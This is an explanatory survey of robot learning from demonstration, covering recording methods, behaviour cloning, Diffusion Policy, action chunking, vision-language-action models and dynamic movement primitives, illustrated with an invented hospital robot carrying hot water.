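# Learning from demonstration in robotics: the main methods and why their safety is hard to assure

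## What learning from demonstration is and how demonstrations are recorded

Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning or programming by demonstration, is a way of teaching robots by example. A person performs a task, sensors record the performance, and a learning method turns the recordings into behaviour that the robot can produce without help. *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues, 2020) describes learning from demonstration as the acquisition of new skills by imitating an expert. Here, "expert" means the person whose behaviour the sensors record, or who corrects the robot later, whatever that person's skill.

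Learning from demonstration took hold in manufacturing in the early 1980s. *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008) describes systems in which an operator steered a robot arm by remote control while a computer stored the gripper's position, the forces on the object and the locations of obstacles. Software split this record into key points joined by simple moves. Because human movement varies and sensors are noisy, developers then merged several recordings into "if-then" rules built on terms such as "in contact" and "close to", and a programmer had to define "close" numerically. Machine learning gradually took over that work, and the aim shifted from copying one movement to generalising across many. Later uses include surgical assistance, feeding and dressing (Calinon, *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)*) and driving (Ravichandar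 and colleagues). In all of them, many of the task's requirements are implicit in the examples and never written out. This saves a great deal of work, but it leaves anyone checking the robot's safety without a full specification to check it against.

### Programming, rewards and examples

The older way to make a robot do a task is to program its sequence of movements by hand. The programmer must know robot programming languages and kinematics, the geometry that links joint angles to the position of the hand. Barekatain, Habibi and Voos (2024), in *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing*, point out that a change in the task or surroundings means programming the robot again. Motion-planning software reduces this work by computing the path, but someone must still specify the goal locations and intermediate points, and do so again when the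 environment changes.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the robot tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, a numerical score whose formula a designer has fixed in advance. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that people find it hard to put their preferences into a formula, and that a learning system may exploit whatever the formula leaves out. The trial and error can also be costly or dangerous. For example, a robot learning to carry hot water outside a simulator would spill a lot of it while learning.

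Demonstration is the natural choice when people can show the right behaviour but can't program it or define a way to score it. Chernova and Thomaz (2014), in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, distinguish two sorts of user. One is a householder with no programming experience, whose kitchen has its own layout and rules, such as which knife must stay out of the dishwasher. The other is a trained specialist who can control a machine whose dynamics engineers don't understand well enough to write a controller. Barekatain and colleagues add a commercial motive, which is that factories are moving from long runs of one product to small batches of many, so they have to pay for reprogramming more often.

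Ravichandar and colleagues note that a robot that learns from demonstrations can do no better than its teacher unless its designers also let it explore. Gammelli and colleagues advise considering reinforcement learning where a good simulator lets the robot practice cheaply and safely, and they warn that imitation may work poorly when the expert is inconsistent. Designers can also combine the two approaches. Billard and colleagues saw demonstration partly as a way to shorten a search, since a good example gives the learner a place to start and a bad one rules out part of the search space.

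Much of the field uses methods from supervised learning, which fits a function to pairs of inputs and correct outputs. But in learning from demonstration, the recorded body may not be the robot's, physical limits constrain which outputs make sense, and each example takes an expert's time. In ordinary supervised learning, outputs also don't affect later inputs, whereas a robot's action changes what its cameras record a moment later, so a mistake can lead it into situations that no expert demonstrated.

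### A cup of hot water

In an invented example, a robot arm on a hospital ward has to carry a cup of hot water from a trolley to a patient's bedside table. The arm has seven joints and a gripper. One camera is on its wrist and another is on the wall, and the arm's computer issues a new command ten times a second.

The *state* is the true situation of the robot and its surroundings. Gammelli and colleagues define it as the smallest set of variables that, together with all future control inputs, determines how the system will evolve, regardless of its past. Here it would include the angle and speed of every joint, the tilt of the cup, the level and sloshing of the water, and the positions of the table and the patient's hands. Engineers leave out what they judge irrelevant. For example, they can ignore the tyres and suspension when modelling a city car, but not a racing car. They might leave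 out the water's temperature because it barely affects how the water moves, but it greatly affects what happens if the water lands on someone.

An *observation* is the sensor data about the state, in this case two camera images and a set of joint readings. It never captures the whole state. For example, no sensor on this arm measures temperature, and a blanket may hide the patient's hand from both cameras.

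An *action* is the command for one step, in this case a speed for each joint and an instruction to open or close the gripper. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. With $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $\pi$ for the policy,

$$a_t = \pi(o_t).$$

If the trip takes twenty seconds it contains 200 decisions, and that number is the *horizon*, written $T$. One complete execution of the trip by the learned policy is a *rollout*. A *demonstration* has the same form, except that the expert chose the actions:

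$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{T-1}, a_{T-1}).$$

Fifty such recordings would contain 10,000 pairs of observation and action. Designers often attach a context to each recording, such as a description of the task or which side of the bed the table is on.

Someone also has to decide how much of the task each demonstration should cover. Barekatain and colleagues recommend recording the whole task when its steps follow a fixed order, because software can then divide the recording into steps automatically. When the sequence branches, they recommend demonstrating each step separately. Their example is inserting a part into a tight hole, which may fail and need another attempt from a new position. Reaching for the cup, lifting it, carrying it and lowering it onto the table follow a fixed order if the table is clear, but the sequence branches if the table is covered in magazines. If the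 nurse who teaches the robot has only shown it an empty table, the recordings contain no example of what to do when the table is covered.

### Three ways of recording

The nurse can take hold of the arm and lead it through the trip, a method called kinesthetic teaching. The motors often cancel the arm's weight so that it moves easily, and the joint sensors record angles and torques. The method needs no equipment beyond the robot and little training. The robot can make every recorded movement, because it made each one during the demonstration. Chernova and Thomaz add that the teacher feels where the arm's reach ends and so gets a sense of what the robot can do.

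However, the data are rough, because even skilled teachers produce jerky motion that engineers usually have to smooth before training. Calinon observes that a person can control only a few joints at a time by hand, which tends to exclude very fast movements, and Ravichandar and colleagues find the method poorly suited to legged robots and robotic hands. Force data are the least reliable, because the torque readings mix the teacher's push with the resistance of whatever the robot is touching. For this reason, Barekatain and colleagues consider the method limiting where the robot has to learn how hard to press. Guiding a large arm is also tiring, and the teacher stands within its reach and close to whatever it carries, in this case a cup of hot water.

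In teleoperation, the teacher controls the robot through a device such as a joystick, a virtual-reality headset, a haptic device that pushes back on the hand, or an exoskeleton. The robot still performs the task and records it through its own sensors. Because the teacher no longer touches the arm, a force sensor at the wrist registers only the contact between the robot and the object. The teacher need not be in the room, so many people can contribute demonstrations over a network. Teleoperation also works for humanoids and underwater robots that nobody could lead by hand. It can also isolate one aspect of a task. For example, Barekatain and colleagues cite a joystick on which some buttons change only the speed of the motion while others shift the position of the gripper. However, teleoperation requires people to design the interface, train the operators, keep the delay on the link short and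 fit an emergency stop.

Sources differ on whether teleoperation suits tasks that involve contact. Barekatain and colleagues recommend it because the force record is clean. *SEED-UMI* (2026), which presents a wearable alternative, objects that remote control keeps the operator from feeling the contact, so the replayed motion can press too hard and damage fragile things. The two claims are compatible, because sensors can cleanly record a push that was clumsy because the operator couldn't feel it. The objection comes from the designers of a rival device, and it applies less to interfaces that give the operator some force feedback.

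The nurse could also carry the cup while sensors record the demonstration. This is called passive observation, and it is the easiest method for the teacher. Cameras, depth sensors, markers on the skin or a suit fitted with motion sensors track the body, though some systems track only the objects. The recordings aren't tied to one model of robot, so Barekatain and colleagues consider the method the best fit for very large collections covering many tasks. But bodies and furniture block the view, quick movements blur, and plain video doesn't directly measure how firmly the nurse gripped the cup. The recordings also contain no robot actions, so software has to infer them. This works less well for more intricate tasks, which is one reason the method remains uncommon in manufacturing.

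Some arrangements fall between these. In shadowing, the robot copies the teacher's movements as they happen and records the result through its own sensors. In learning from critique, the teacher rates the robot's attempts instead of demonstrating the task.

### The correspondence problem

A person's body and senses differ from a robot's, and translating between them is called the correspondence problem. For example, a camera does not register changes in a scene as human eyes do, and a gripper does not apply force as a hand does (Chernova and Thomaz). *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) divided the translation into two mappings, and later work has kept this division.

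The *record mapping* leads from what the teacher experiences to what the dataset contains. *Experimental and causal view on information integration in autonomous agents* (2016) describes it as which aspects of the demonstration the set-up measures and records. The *embodiment mapping* leads from the dataset to the robot's body, and concerns whether the robot can carry out the recorded actions unchanged and would then observe something similar. A university wiki page, *A summary of “A Survey of Robot Learning From Demonstration”*, asks of the record mapping whether the dataset holds exactly the states and actions that the teacher experienced, and of the embodiment mapping whether the robot would observe and execute those same states and actions. If so, the mapping is the identity and changes nothing. Otherwise, a function must convert each pair, $g_R(o,a)$ for the record mapping and $g_E(o,a)$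 for the embodiment mapping.

Guiding the arm by hand and teleoperation both make the embodiment mapping trivial, because the robot's own body produces the data. When the robot learns from watching a person, the mapping has to be worked out. Chernova and Thomaz describe a motion suit that recorded 35 joint movements of its wearer, which researchers used to teach drumming and tennis swings to a humanoid that had 30. These can't be matched one to one, so somebody must choose what to preserve. *A Modular Approach to the Embodiment of Hand Motions from Human Demonstrations* (2022) uses separate pieces of software for the two mappings in a five-fingered robot hand. Motion capture tracks the human hand, a record mapping infers its pose, and an embodiment mapping transfers the pose to the robot's fingers. The paper justifies the extra work on the grounds that guiding five fingers and a wrist by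 hand is awkward, and remote control restricts what the demonstrator can do.

The coordinates used to record a demonstration also affect what it captures and how easily another robot can use it. Joint angles specify one arm's motion exactly but are of little use to a different arm. The gripper's path through space transfers between arms much more easily, as Barekatain and colleagues explain, but it omits the elbow's position. That matters on a hospital ward, where the elbow could hit a drip stand beside the bed.

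Gaps in the record mapping are harder to notice, and they can remain even when the robot's own body makes the movement, because teachers act on information that the dataset lacks. Suppose the nurse, steering the arm by remote control from the bedside, hears the patient say that she is about to sit up, and slows down. The recording shows the arm slowing but not the reason. Chernova and Thomaz report that such missing information sometimes makes it impossible for the robot to learn the task correctly. They also cite a few groups that dealt with this by letting the teacher look only at a screen showing the robot's camera picture. This matches the teacher's view to the robot's, but the teacher will presumably steer somewhat worse.

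### Recording devices in 2026

Current devices are designed to solve much of the correspondence problem in hardware, by giving the demonstrator something shaped like the robot. The simplest version is a pair of mechanically identical arms. The operator moves a leader arm, and a follower arm mirrors it. In the set-up that the glossary page *Teleoperation* presents as the most common for imitation learning, a computer samples the joint angles thirty times a second while cameras film the scene, and both the angles and the video go into the training set. At that rate, the twenty-second trip with the cup produces 600 sets of joint angles. Because the follower performs the task during the demonstration, the recorded motions don't have to be translated to a different body, but every hour of data requires a robot's time as well as a person's.

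*SEED-UMI* removes the robot from the main recording session. A person wears an exoskeleton on the hand and handles objects directly, feeling the contact, and the robot hand has a matching exoskeleton. What remains is to convert exoskeleton readings into robot commands, and this happens in two stages. The researchers first move the robot hand and record its joint positions $q_t$ together with the readings $e_t$ of the exoskeleton mounted on it. From these they fit a function

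$$f(e_t, h_t) = q_t,$$

where $h_t$ holds the previous few readings, their rates of change and a marker for whether each joint is opening or closing. The history is presumably there because a linkage with some play in it can give the same reading for slightly different joint positions. In the second stage the robot replays each human demonstration through $f$. The exoskeleton on the robot now gives its own readings, and wherever these depart from the human's, the difference serves to correct $f$. The policy itself then trains only on data that people collected in the real world, without simulation or reinforcement learning.

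*Doing More with Less* (2026) proposes using the same robotic hands for the demonstration and on the robot. The operator would wear them on the forearms while a head-mounted camera records the scene from the operator's viewpoint, and the robot would use them afterwards. The paper describes a plan and does not yet report a robot trained this way. According to the paper, sharing the hands should reduce the need to convert between hand designs, but differences in the arms and observation systems would remain.

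Their design also shows that a recorder can widen the gap between teacher and dataset while narrowing the gap between dataset and robot. The forearm mount lets the operator feel the weight of a grasped object, but the planned observations are camera images and motor positions, neither of which measures weight directly. An operator carrying the cup would feel that it was full to the brim and slow down, and the record would contain the slower movement without the reason for it. The designers suggest adding force sensors in both phases if such information turns out to matter, as it probably would for a cup of hot water.

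### What the robot learns: a policy, a reward or a plan

Researchers sort the methods by how the demonstrations come in and also by what comes out. Ravichandar and colleagues distinguish three outcomes.

Some methods learn the policy directly. The simplest is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to fit a policy to the expert's recorded actions. In the cup example, the learned policy takes the current observation and returns joint speeds. Some policies depend mainly on the time since the start, on the assumption that this and the starting conditions are enough to choose the right action. Such a policy would lower the cup at the eighteenth second even if the patient had pushed the table away at the tenth. Other policies take an estimate of the state or the raw camera images as input.

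A method may instead learn a reward function, a score that makes the expert's behaviour come out as the best available. This is inverse reinforcement learning. From the nurse's trips it might infer that tilt costs a lot, that passing over the patient costs more and that haste is worth little. The robot then has to find a policy $\pi$ that earns the highest expected total,

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

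where $R$ is the learned reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Calinon compares the contrast between copying actions and extracting objectives to one that students of animal behaviour draw between mimicking a movement and pursuing the same goal by one's own means.

The remaining outcome is a plan, a sequence of larger steps with conditions attached, such as grasp the cup, lift it, carry it, check that the table is clear, lower it, and let go. A plan suits tasks with several stages and leaves the fine control of the joints to other software. These categories have changed somewhat. Argall and colleagues earlier divided the methods into matching functions, models of the system's dynamics, and plans, and placed reward learning under the dynamics models.

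In Chernova and Thomaz's view, the way demonstrations are recorded does little to restrict which of these a designer can learn from them. Recordings without actions are a partial exception, because a designer can't fit a policy to the expert's actions without a record of them. Such recordings can still convey a goal. In one project that Chernova and Thomaz describe, people taught a rugged outdoor robot by drawing paths on a two-dimensional map, and the robot's existing planning and control software computed how to drive along them.

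## Copying the expert's actions

Behaviour cloning is the most direct way to turn demonstrations into behaviour. It fits a policy to the expert's recorded actions by supervised learning alone. The robot doesn't practise the task or receive corrections while it learns.

### ALVINN

An early example is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built in the late 1980s to steer a Carnegie Mellon University van along the road. A neural network is a function made of layers of simple, connected units. Training adjusts the strengths, or weights, of the connections.

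The first version learned from computer-drawn roads rather than from a driver. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a network with 1,217 input units: 960 for a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, 256 for readings from a laser range finder, and one for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units that each stood for a steering direction, from sharp left to sharp right, and one more that updated the light-or-dark signal. The network trained on 1,200 drawings, for which software could calculate the correct steering. On new drawings, it came within two units of the right answer about 90% of the time. It then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather.

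The later version copied a human driver. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* gives practical reasons for the change. The drawings took about six hours to generate, and a network trained on gentle bends performed poorly on sharp ones. The new network was much smaller, with 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, or about 5,000 weights. While a person drove at about 4 miles per hour, a computer paired each camera image with the person's steering direction and adjusted the weights to match. After about five minutes, the network could steer by itself at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of the road that were not in its training data. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt track, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. They drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or they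 reached a difficult intersection.

Recordings of a good driver alone would have caused two problems. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings would contain no examples of steering back from the edge. A long straight stretch would also fill the training set with nearly identical images, and the network would lose its ability to steer through bends.

Pomerleau dealt with the first gap by generating extra training images. Software shifted each camera image sideways to make 14 more, as if the van had been up to 1.75 metres to the left or right, and calculated how the driver's steering should change in each case. For the second gap, he trained the network on a rolling set of 200 images. Each new batch of 15 replaced the ten that the network already handled best and five chosen at random, and the random replacement also removed the driver's momentary mistakes. Because of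 the shifted images, 14 of every 15 examples showed a position the driver had never been in, with a steering direction that came partly from a formula. The formula worked because the geometry of a road is simple, and it would be much harder to write one for a full cup of water that has started to slosh.

### From recordings to a policy

The same procedure applies to the arm that carries hot water to a patient's table. The developer first pools the $N = 10{,}000$ pairs $(o_i, a_i)$ from the nurse's fifty recordings into one dataset, where their order no longer matters. Holding back a few whole recordings for checking is sensible, since neighbouring moments within a recording look almost the same.

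The developer then chooses a network $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all its weights, and a loss, which is a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the nurse's. A common choice is the average squared error,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(o_i) - a_i \rVert^2 .$$

In training, a computer takes a small batch of pairs, calculates the loss, works out how a slight change to each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. The developer can then keep the version of the network with the lowest error on the held-back recordings, as Zhao, Kumar and colleagues did in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023).

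In the rollout the weights stay fixed, and the network chooses all 200 actions in turn, each from the latest observation.

A low loss doesn't guarantee a successful rollout, because small mistakes can still add up until the arm reaches states that the recordings don't cover (compounding error). The loss also weights a one-centimetre error the same in open air as at the rim of the table. Zhao and colleagues observe that people vary their movements more where precision matters less, so much of the error that training tries to remove may be harmless variation.

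### The averaging problem

Suppose a water jug stands halfway along the route. In 25 of the recordings the nurse steers the cup around it to the left, and in the other 25 to the right. Both routes are safe. Just before the jug, the observations in all fifty recordings are almost identical, but the nurse moves the cup sideways at 10 centimetres per second to the left in half of them and to the right in the other half.

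A network that gives one answer for each observation has to choose a single sideways speed $v$. If left is negative and right is positive, its average squared error at that point is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v+10)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(v-10)^2 = v^2 + 100,$$

which is lowest at $v = 0$. The network therefore learns to go straight ahead, into the jug, although no recording contains that movement. In general, the policy that minimises squared error returns the average of the expert's actions for each observation,

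$$\pi^*(o) = \mathbb{E}[\,a \mid o\,],$$

and the average of two good actions can be a bad one.

More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the average more precise. An uneven split doesn't help much either. With 30 recordings to the left and 20 to the right, the average is 2 centimetres per second to the left, which probably still hits the jug. Minimising the absolute error instead of the squared error gives the median, so here the network would learn the majority's speed and go left. But with an even split, every speed between the two has the same absolute error, so the network could still learn one that hits the jug.

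The nurse could agree always to pass on the left. This rule is reasonable for one jug and one teacher, but it is hard to enforce when dozens of people record thousands of tasks and don't notice many of the choices they make.

The alternative is a policy that represents a distribution of actions, so that "left" and "right" can both be likely while "straight ahead" is not. ALVINN's row of output units could do this in a crude way, since two separate groups of units could be active at once. However, Pomerleau reports that at a fork in the road the first network could output two very different directions, and the steering often swung back and forth between them. A policy therefore has to represent both routes and stay with one once it has started.

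### Diffusion Policy

Some networks represent such distributions as a mixture of bell curves, and others sort the possible actions into bins. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Diffusion Policy* that designers using both approaches have trouble specifying how many distinct options there are. Other networks score every possible action, but these proved unstable in training. Chi and colleagues instead adapted diffusion, a technique better known for generating images, in which a network starts from random noise and removes it step by step.

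Training works as follows. The computer takes a recorded sequence of actions $A_t^0$, together with the observations $O_t$ that preceded it. It picks a noise level $k$ at random, adds random noise $\varepsilon^k$ of that size to the actions, and asks the network $\varepsilon_\theta$ to estimate the noise. The loss is the squared error of the estimate,

$$\lVert \varepsilon^k - \varepsilon_\theta(O_t,\; A_t^0 + \varepsilon^k,\; k) \rVert^2 .$$

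In a rollout, the policy starts from pure noise $A_t^K$ and applies the following step $K$ times:

$$A_t^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A_t^k - \gamma\, \varepsilon_\theta(O_t, A_t^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right).$$

Each step subtracts some of the estimated noise and adds a small amount of fresh noise (the last term). The numbers $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ change from step to step on a schedule fixed in advance. The final result, $A_t^0$, is the sequence of actions for the robot.

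Since the loss is again a squared error, it may seem odd that this avoids averaging. The jug shows why it does. Reduce the action to its sideways speed, which was either $-10$ or $+10$ in the recordings, and add noise with a standard deviation of $s$. Given a noisy value $x$, the best estimate of the original speed is

$$10 \tanh\left(\frac{10x}{s^2}\right).$$

If $x = 5$, slightly to the right, and the noise is high, say $s = 30$, the estimate is only about 0.6, because a value of 5 is almost as likely to have come from the left-hand route. When $s = 5$, the estimate is about 9.6. So the network does average at first, but as the noise falls it averages over fewer possibilities, and the value moves towards the closer route. The random starting point and the fresh noise determine which route that is. Over many runs, about half the cups would go left and half right.

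To keep the robot on one route, the policy generates several future actions together and carries out some of them before it plans again. Chi and colleagues found that carrying out eight steps worked best on most of their tasks, which would take the hospital arm 0.8 seconds. By then the cup is visibly to one side of the jug, and only the recordings in which it passed on that side resemble what the cameras show.

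In 2023, Chi and colleagues reported that Diffusion Policy's success rates were 46.9% higher on average than those of the best earlier methods across 15 tasks from four benchmarks. In one test, a real robot arm trained on 136 demonstrations had to push a T-shaped block onto a target and then move out of the way. Diffusion Policy succeeded in 95% of trials, while the best versions of two earlier methods succeeded in 20% and 0%. The researchers counted a trial as a success if the block ended up at least as well placed as in the worst human demonstration. One of the earlier methods got stuck beside the block in 8 of 20 trials, partly because it had learned to copy the demonstrators' pauses.

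In the simulated tests, the results also depended on the demonstrators' skill. In a task for two arms, the camera-based version averaged 93% after 200 demonstrations by skilled operators but 69% after 300 by operators of mixed skill. The results depended on when training stopped, too. In a tool-hanging task, the same version reached 95% at its best but averaged 73% over the last ten saved copies of the network. A developer who wants the best copy has to test them all, which is slow and sometimes risky on a real robot.

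Running the denoising steps also takes time. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 steps but used a shortcut that needs only 10 when the robot is running, which cut the delay to a tenth of a second on a gaming graphics card.

### Action chunking

Zhao and colleagues focused on the number of decisions a policy makes. They built a pair of inexpensive leader and follower arms for under $20,000 and used them to teach delicate two-handed tasks, such as pushing a battery into a remote control. The computer recorded and commanded the arms fifty times a second, so a task of 8 to 14 seconds took 400 to 700 steps. A policy that makes a new decision at each step could drift off course at any of them.

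With action chunking, the network predicts the next $k$ actions together,

$$\pi_\theta(a_t, a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_{t+k-1} \mid o_t),$$

and in the simplest version the robot carries them all out before it looks again. With $k = 100$, a task of 400 to 700 steps needs only four to seven decisions. Chunks also help with pauses. When a demonstrator stops for a moment, the images before, during and after the pause are nearly the same, so a network that predicts one step at a time may learn to stay still indefinitely. If the chunk covers the whole pause, it also includes the movement that ends it.

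The simplest version moves jerkily, because new camera images affect the motion only once per chunk. Zhao and colleagues therefore had the network predict a new chunk at every step. Several overlapping chunks then contain a prediction for the current moment, and the robot uses their weighted average, with weights

$$w_i = e^{-m i},$$

where $i = 0$ is the oldest prediction and $m$ is a constant. The oldest prediction counts most, and a smaller $m$ lets new observations take effect sooner.

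Their network also handles variation among demonstrators. During training, a second network condenses the person's actions into a few numbers, called the "style", and passes them to the policy. The style can then account for whether the person took a left-hand or right-hand route, so the policy is less likely to average the two. In operation, the robot runs without the second network, and the style is set to zero, the middle of its range. This makes the robot's behaviour repeatable, but the method does not guarantee that the middle style corresponds to a safe route when the demonstrations split evenly.

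To measure the effect of chunking, the researchers trained separate policies with different chunk lengths on two simulated tasks, without averaging overlapping chunks. The success rate rose from 1% with single steps to 44% with chunks of 100 steps, then fell slightly with chunks of 200 and 400, when the robot was acting with few new observations.

The full method learned each task on real arms from 50 demonstrations, or 100 for the hardest, and was tested in 25 trials per task. It inserted a battery in 96% of trials, put a shoe on a model foot in 92%, opened a zip bag in 88% and a small cup in 84%, and hung a piece of tape on a box in 64%. In the sixth task, it threaded a cable tie through its own loop in only 20% of trials. The robot picked up the tie in 92% of trials, but the loop was barely visible in the camera images because the tie and the table were both black. The strongest earlier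 method tested on all six tasks never completed any of them.

Variation in human demonstrations also lowered the success rate. In a simulated task of handing a cube from one robot arm to the other, the rate was 86% when a scripted program supplied the demonstrations and 50% when a person did.

Longer chunks also slow the robot's reaction to surprises. At fifty steps a second, a 100-step chunk lasts two seconds, which is a long time if a patient suddenly reaches for the cup. Averaging overlapping chunks reduces the delay, but predictions made before the patient moved still influence the arm.

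Diffusion Policy and action chunking do more than remedy averaging. In simulations by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, ordinary cloning with squared error drifted badly even though the expert had just one way of acting. Diffusion Policy did better, and adding chunks improved it further.

### Vision-language-action models

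Zhao and colleagues trained a new network of about 80 million weights from scratch for every task. The one that inserted batteries knew nothing about shoes. A vision-language-action model is an attempt to cover many tasks, and often several kinds of robot, with one network. It adds a verbal instruction $\ell$ to the input,

$$\pi_\theta(a_t, \ldots, a_{t+k-1} \mid o_t, \ell),$$

so that the same picture of a ward can lead to different movements depending on whether the nurse asks for the cup or the magazines.

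Developers usually start with a network that has already learned to connect images with text, then train it further on robot data. The first stage can teach it what a jug looks like from many pictures unrelated to robots. The second stage has to teach it how to move, and is still essentially behaviour cloning on recorded actions. These models also reuse existing techniques for representing actions. Simchowitz and colleagues mention both diffusion-style networks and networks that turn actions into discrete symbols, much as language models treat words. Gammelli and colleagues place these models within a wider move towards end-to-end design, in which one network replaces separate software for perception, planning and control. Engineers then have fewer intermediate results to inspect, which is a drawback for safety.

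Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics line shows the state of the method in late 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July, and it divides the work between two models. A reasoning model takes the instruction, plans jobs that last several minutes and follows their progress on video. A separate vision-language-action model turns what the robot sees and hears into motor commands (The Next Web, *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*). A smaller version runs on the robot itself.

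The training data for Google's Gemini Robotics 2 came from people operating robots remotely, video examples and simulation. According to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*, the developers had trained the model specifically for every task in the launch video, including screwing in a light bulb and tying up a rubbish bag.

Success varied widely with the task. With ordinary two-finger grippers, the model completed precise insertions 89.6% of the time and packed tools 78.9% of the time, according to Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2*. With a five-fingered hand, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, perhaps because screwing a bulb in requires lining up the thread first.

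Parada announced the next version on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). DeepMind tested it on more than 200 laboratory tasks and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the task (Infobae, *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz*, 2026). These gains are relative, so they are hard to interpret without the earlier success rates. Even if the success rate on the bulb task doubled, the robot would still fail more than one time in four.

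The most practical test took place on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle required. DeepMind reported a 96% success rate and called the work a pilot. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* describes the job as assembling components, but Infobae's fuller account describes sorting, which is probably easier.

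Zhao and colleagues' battery robot also scored 96%, succeeding in 24 of 25 trials. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 80% to 99.9%. Neither Infobae nor UA.News gives the number of trials behind the factory figure, so its precision can't be judged from their reports. They also don't separate tasks the model had trained on from unfamiliar ones. The rates are therefore best read as evidence about tasks the developers had prepared for, not about how the robot would handle a request nobody had anticipated.

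### General-purpose models and the need for demonstrations

On 18 November, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) published a stronger claim in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, writing that general-purpose frontier models are showing an "astonishing ability" to run robots. They link the phrase to a Google developers' post on using Gemini Hydrogen for robotics. Kumari (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen AI model*, describes Hydrogen as a fast model for everyday work such as coding, research, data analysis and writing. If such a model can control a robot, recording demonstrations may no longer be necessary.

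A general-purpose model could run a robot by deciding what should happen next and leaving the movement to other software, or by producing the motor commands itself. There is good evidence that models can do the first. The reasoning model in Gemini Robotics 2 can direct a four-legged Spot robot to fetch a snack, presumably with Spot's own software moving the legs. According to Infobae, the general-purpose language model Gemini 4 Argon supervises the robot's decisions in the newer system. Models used this way could replace demonstrations that teach the order of steps, such as checking that the table is clear before lowering the cup, but the arm would still need to be taught how to lower a full cup without spilling it.

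Recent systems still rely on task-specific training for that kind of skill. The head of Apptronik, which makes Apollo 2, said that the models improved a great deal over a few weeks of additional training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. Each recording can now contribute more, however. Google DeepMind says that its on-device model can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data, which Dutchcowboys reports as fewer than 200 examples. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues needed 50 to 100 demonstrations for a single task on a single pair of arms. Developers are also replacing some recordings with simulations. According to UA.News, DeepMind used Argon to generate thousands of simulations from real camera data, which helped the robot generalise to new tasks and conditions.

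Rachman and colleagues describe versatile AI robots as still "glitchy". They calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day. Such errors, they write, could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. At 96%, the hospital arm would fail on one trip in 25. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, told reporters that closing the remaining 4% gap would be difficult. Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, said that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different things. A hospital that wanted one robot to carry hot water very reliably would therefore probably still need to collect many demonstrations of that specific task.

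## Learning stable motions and task plans

A network trained by behaviour cloning can output almost any sequence of actions, so its design doesn't guarantee that the hospital arm will reach the patient's table. Another family of methods starts from an equation whose solutions provably end at the goal, and uses the demonstrations only to shape the route. Engineers call a reusable piece of movement like this a movement primitive. Calinon describes primitives as building blocks that a robot can run one after another or several at once.

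### Dynamic movement primitives

Ijspeert, Nakanishi and Schaal (2002), in *Learning Attractor Landscapes for Learning Motor Primitives*, suggested taking a simple controller that already works and transforming it into the complex one the task needs, instead of learning from scratch. The result is the dynamic movement primitive, which treats the hand as if a damped spring were pulling it to the goal. For one coordinate of the hand's position, and leaving out a factor that sets the overall speed, the equation in Ijspeert, Nakanishi and colleagues' *Dynamical Movement Primitives* (2013) amounts to

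$$\ddot{y} = K(g - y) - D\dot{y} + (g - y_0)\,f(p).$$

Here $y$ is the position, $\dot{y}$ the velocity, $\ddot{y}$ the acceleration, $y_0$ the start and $g$ the goal. The first term is the spring, which pulls harder the further the hand is from the goal. The second is the damper, which resists motion, and setting $D = 2\sqrt{K}$ lets the spring settle quickly without oscillating. The last is the forcing term, which bends the path into the shape the expert demonstrated:

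$$f(p) = p\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\psi_i(p)}{\sum_i \psi_i(p)}, \qquad \dot{p} = -\lambda p.$$

Each $\psi_i$ is a bump that is active during one part of the movement, and the robot learns the weights $w_i$. The variable $p$ acts as a clock that decays from 1 towards 0. As it decays, the forcing term fades and leaves the spring and damper, which can come to rest only at $g$.

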